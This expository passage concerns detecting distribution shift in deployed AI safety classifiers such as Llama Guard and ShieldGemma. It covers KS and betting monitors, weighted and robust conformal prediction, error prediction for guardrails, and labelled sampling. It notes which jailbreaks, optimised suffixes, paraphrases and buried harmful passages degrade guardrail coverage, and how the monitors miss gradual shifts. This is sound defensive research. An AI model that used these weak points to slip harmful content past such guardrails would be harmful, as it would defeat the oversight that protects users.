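In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which have 86 million parameters each, and the far larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched abruptly to 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, or prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 combinations.

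The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It raised an alarm in all 800 streams, though sometimes before the switch. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as control-validated detections, meaning the alarm came after the switch and a paired stream without a shift produced no alarm. For these detections, the average delay after the switch was 39.7 inputs with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200.

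The monitor's delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With Llama Guard, the monitor took 70 inputs to react to paraphrases and 28 to react to suffixes. With DeBERTa, it took 28 for paraphrases and 37 for suffixes. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor tuned on one classifier will react as quickly on another.

Leong cautions that the benchmark measures whether a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that caught every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm, while one that scored them all like harmless prompts would not. Some of the shifts also have misleading names. The test software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of the long texts.

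These alarms also don't show that the shift exceeds any particular radius. In one of the DeBERTa experiments, the alarm threshold was 0.292, with 100 reference scores. For a window of 100, the sampling allowance above is 0.296, so a distance just over the threshold doesn't prove a positive shift, let alone one larger than ρ.

Real traffic seldom changes all at once. In a simulation where new prompts replaced a constant share of the traffic, the KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 inputs. Replacing 4% of harmful prompts can raise a miss rate from 1% to 5%.

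### False alarms

On the streams without a shift, each 500 inputs long, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with a million inputs a day receives the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so these rates would produce 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

Mixed traffic makes false alarms more common. Leong assembled 3,768 prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, and kept only those that DeBERTa scored as safe. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the monitor reacts to any difference in scores, including a harmless one. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. However, if that sample already contains the shift the developer wants to find, the monitor will treat the shift as normal.

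A betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new input. If there is no shift, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Leong's version detected all 120 shifts and raised no false alarm in 40 streams. Its guarantee was only approximate, because the expected score came from a sample. Given the same reference scores, the KS monitor was faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and shift.

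A developer can also use such a bet to test an assumed radius. If at most 2% of test traffic scores above 0.5 and the assumed total variation radius is 0.05, then at most 7% of deployment traffic can score above 0.5. The developer multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.93 = 2.86 for each input above 0.5 and by 1 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.86 for each other input. If 20% of inputs now score above 0.5, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 40 inputs on average. This alarm does refute the radius, with 95% confidence.

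### Reweighting the old data

After an alarm, a developer may want to repair the guarantee without waiting for labels. Weighted conformal prediction attempts this.

Ordinary conformal prediction gives each input a set of labels instead of a single label. The developer takes calibration examples with known labels and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. The developer then sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, every possible label is scored the same way, and the set contains those whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on it, and otherwise it abstains. As long as old and new inputs are exchangeable, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. The share of sets that contain the correct label is called the coverage.

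In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the guarantee for this kind of shift by weighting each calibration example and the new input in proportion to *L*(*x*), the weight from the divergence formulas. To estimate *L*, they train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability *c* of being new, then *L* is proportional to *c*/(1 − *c*).

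One test of this weighting used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, each described by five variables. An artificial shift lowered coverage from 90% to 82.2%. Exact weights brought it back to 90.8%, and estimated weights brought it to 91.0%.

Uneven weights make the calibration set act like a smaller one, with an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i L(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i L(X_i)^2} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2},$$

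where χ² is the chi-square divergence. When disguised prompts grow from 10% to half of the harmful traffic, the divergence is 1.78, so 3,000 calibration prompts are worth about 1,080. Guarantees that scale with the largest weight can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small region becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly changes. Such a guarantee treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller, although its effective size falls by only about a sixth.

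If only the share of harmful traffic changes, the weights are easy to calculate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same method to this case, called label shift, with weights that depend only on the label. If the share of harmful inputs rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, each harmful example gets a weight of 10 and each acceptable one a weight of about 0.99. The developer must know the new share but doesn't need to estimate anything about the texts.

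### How the weights collapsed

Leong applied the weighted method to the four classifiers after an alarm. A logistic regression compared 300 calibration examples with the new inputs, using the classifiers' internal representations of 768 to 4,096 numbers each, and the software limited every weight to between 0.1 and 10. For paraphrased prompts, with a target of 90%, the coverage was as follows:

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
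|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For the last three classifiers, the regression separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration example almost no chance of being new, so all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the weighting had no effect and the effective sample size stayed at 300. A developer who watches only that number would think nothing was wrong.

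One cause is that each input is represented by more numbers than there are inputs to learn from. In a control without a shift, the regression separated two random halves of Text-Moderation's harmless data with 94% accuracy on the training examples, but did no better than chance on new ones. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before the regression raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 128 dimensions, the weights for both classifiers collapsed again. Leong didn't measure the gain in coverage on the other shifts.

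I would not read these gains as a restored guarantee, and neither does the paper.

 

The calibration examples were all harmless and the new inputs were all labelled harmful, so the two groups had little in common, and the regression's separation of them was partly correct. Higher coverage may also have come from larger sets that contain both labels, on which the system abstains. Leong did not measure how often that happened.

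The regression doesn't work as a source of weights, but it can still be used for monitoring. If it distinguishes old inputs from new ones with a balanced accuracy of *a* on held-out examples, the total variation distance is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. A balanced accuracy of 70% therefore means that a guarantee with a radius below 0.4 no longer applies. Because the regression uses representations instead of scores, it can detect changes that don't affect the scores.

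Other ways of finding weights are more stable. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses weights within fixed limits so that the reweighted old inputs resemble the new ones on average. In tests on predicting molecular properties, this cut the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. A variant sets aside new inputs that resemble nothing in the calibration data and makes no claim about them, but for a guardrail, those may be the inputs for which a guarantee matters most. *KMM-CP* notes that the finite-sample guarantee holds only for exact weights, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that estimation error nullifies it.

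### Guarding against a whole ball

Cauchois and colleagues raise the threshold, without using weights, to keep coverage at its target for every distribution in a divergence ball. The worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile at a higher level. For 90% coverage, this is the 95% quantile for a total variation radius of 0.05 and the 96.1% quantile for a chi-square radius of 0.1 (in the convention used here).

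The same theory also gives a lower bound on coverage when the shift exceeds the radius. With the 95% quantile and a true total variation distance of 0.12, coverage is still at least about 83%. But a monitor gives only a lower limit on that distance, so the developer can't tell from an alarm how much coverage is left.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for two changes at once: every score may move by up to η, and a share ρ of the probability may move anywhere. As *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restates the result, the threshold for an error rate α and *K* calibration scores is

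$$\text{Quantile}_{\,1-\alpha+\rho+\frac{2+\rho-\alpha}{K}} + \eta.$$

With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, η = 0.02 and 1,000 scores, the developer takes the 95.2% quantile of the scores and adds 0.02. Setting η to zero gives the total variation ball, and setting ρ to zero gives a type-∞ Wasserstein ball around the scores.

These methods need no density ratio, but they become useless under a large shift. Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 points on paraphrased prompts, so a total variation ball that included this shift would need a radius of about 0.7. For a target of 90%, any radius above 0.1 requires a quantile above 100%, which puts every label in every set, so the guarantee holds only because the system abstains on everything. Weighting can in principle handle much larger shifts, if the old data cover the new inputs and the weights are right. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* combines the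 two approaches, which gives smaller sets than a single ball for the whole shift but requires estimating the weights again.

### Predicting a guardrail's errors

Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading live prompts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) therefore trains or prompts a second model to predict whether each guardrail verdict is correct. The second model receives the input and the verdict, but not the guardrail's internals. The paper holds out each of 13 public datasets in turn, so the second model is always tested on a dataset it has not learned from.

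The best results came from the language model GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions:

| Guardrail | Verdicts that were correct | Correctness predictions that were right | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

A predictor that calls every verdict correct would get the scores in the first column. For a guardrail that is right 99% of the time, this predictor would score 99%, leaving almost nothing to gain. Faulkner and colleagues find that the gain generally shrinks as guardrails get better.

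Some of the smaller models also output a probability that each verdict was correct. On unseen datasets, even the best of them had an average calibration error of about 20 percentage points, far too large to distinguish a 1% miss rate from a 4% one. Ranking verdicts by these probabilities was more useful. An operator who kept only the highest-ranked verdicts could hold the error rate to 15% and still keep between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts and for abstaining, but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

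### What a small labelled sample adds

Labeling live traffic measures the failure rate directly, without assuming a radius, but harmful inputs are rare, so a tight bound requires many labels. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 990. Reviewers label 1,000 random inputs that passed and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of the passed inputs are harmful. That could still mean 3,000 misses a day, a miss rate of 75%. To show that the miss rate is at most 5%, the reviewers would have to label about 57,000 passed inputs without finding a miss.

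Refuting a bound takes much less work, because reviewers can go straight to the inputs that look suspicious, using a ranking like CorrectGuard's. If the classifier catches 990 prompts in a day, a worst-case miss rate of 4.1% allows about 42 misses. If reviewers confirm 60, the miss rate for that day is at least 5.7%, with a lower confidence limit of about 4.6%, so the bound has failed however many inputs they left unread. This assumes 60 independent prompts, not one bypass sent 60 times. The labels don't show whether the shift exceeded the radius or the tested miss rate was too low, but reading the missed prompts may.

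Some developers can collect harmful live prompts without relying on the classifier's verdict, for example by following up a random sample of accounts. If the classifier caught all of 300 such independent prompts, its current miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The new prompts can then replace the old test set as the nominal distribution, so the radius has to cover only the changes since they arrived.
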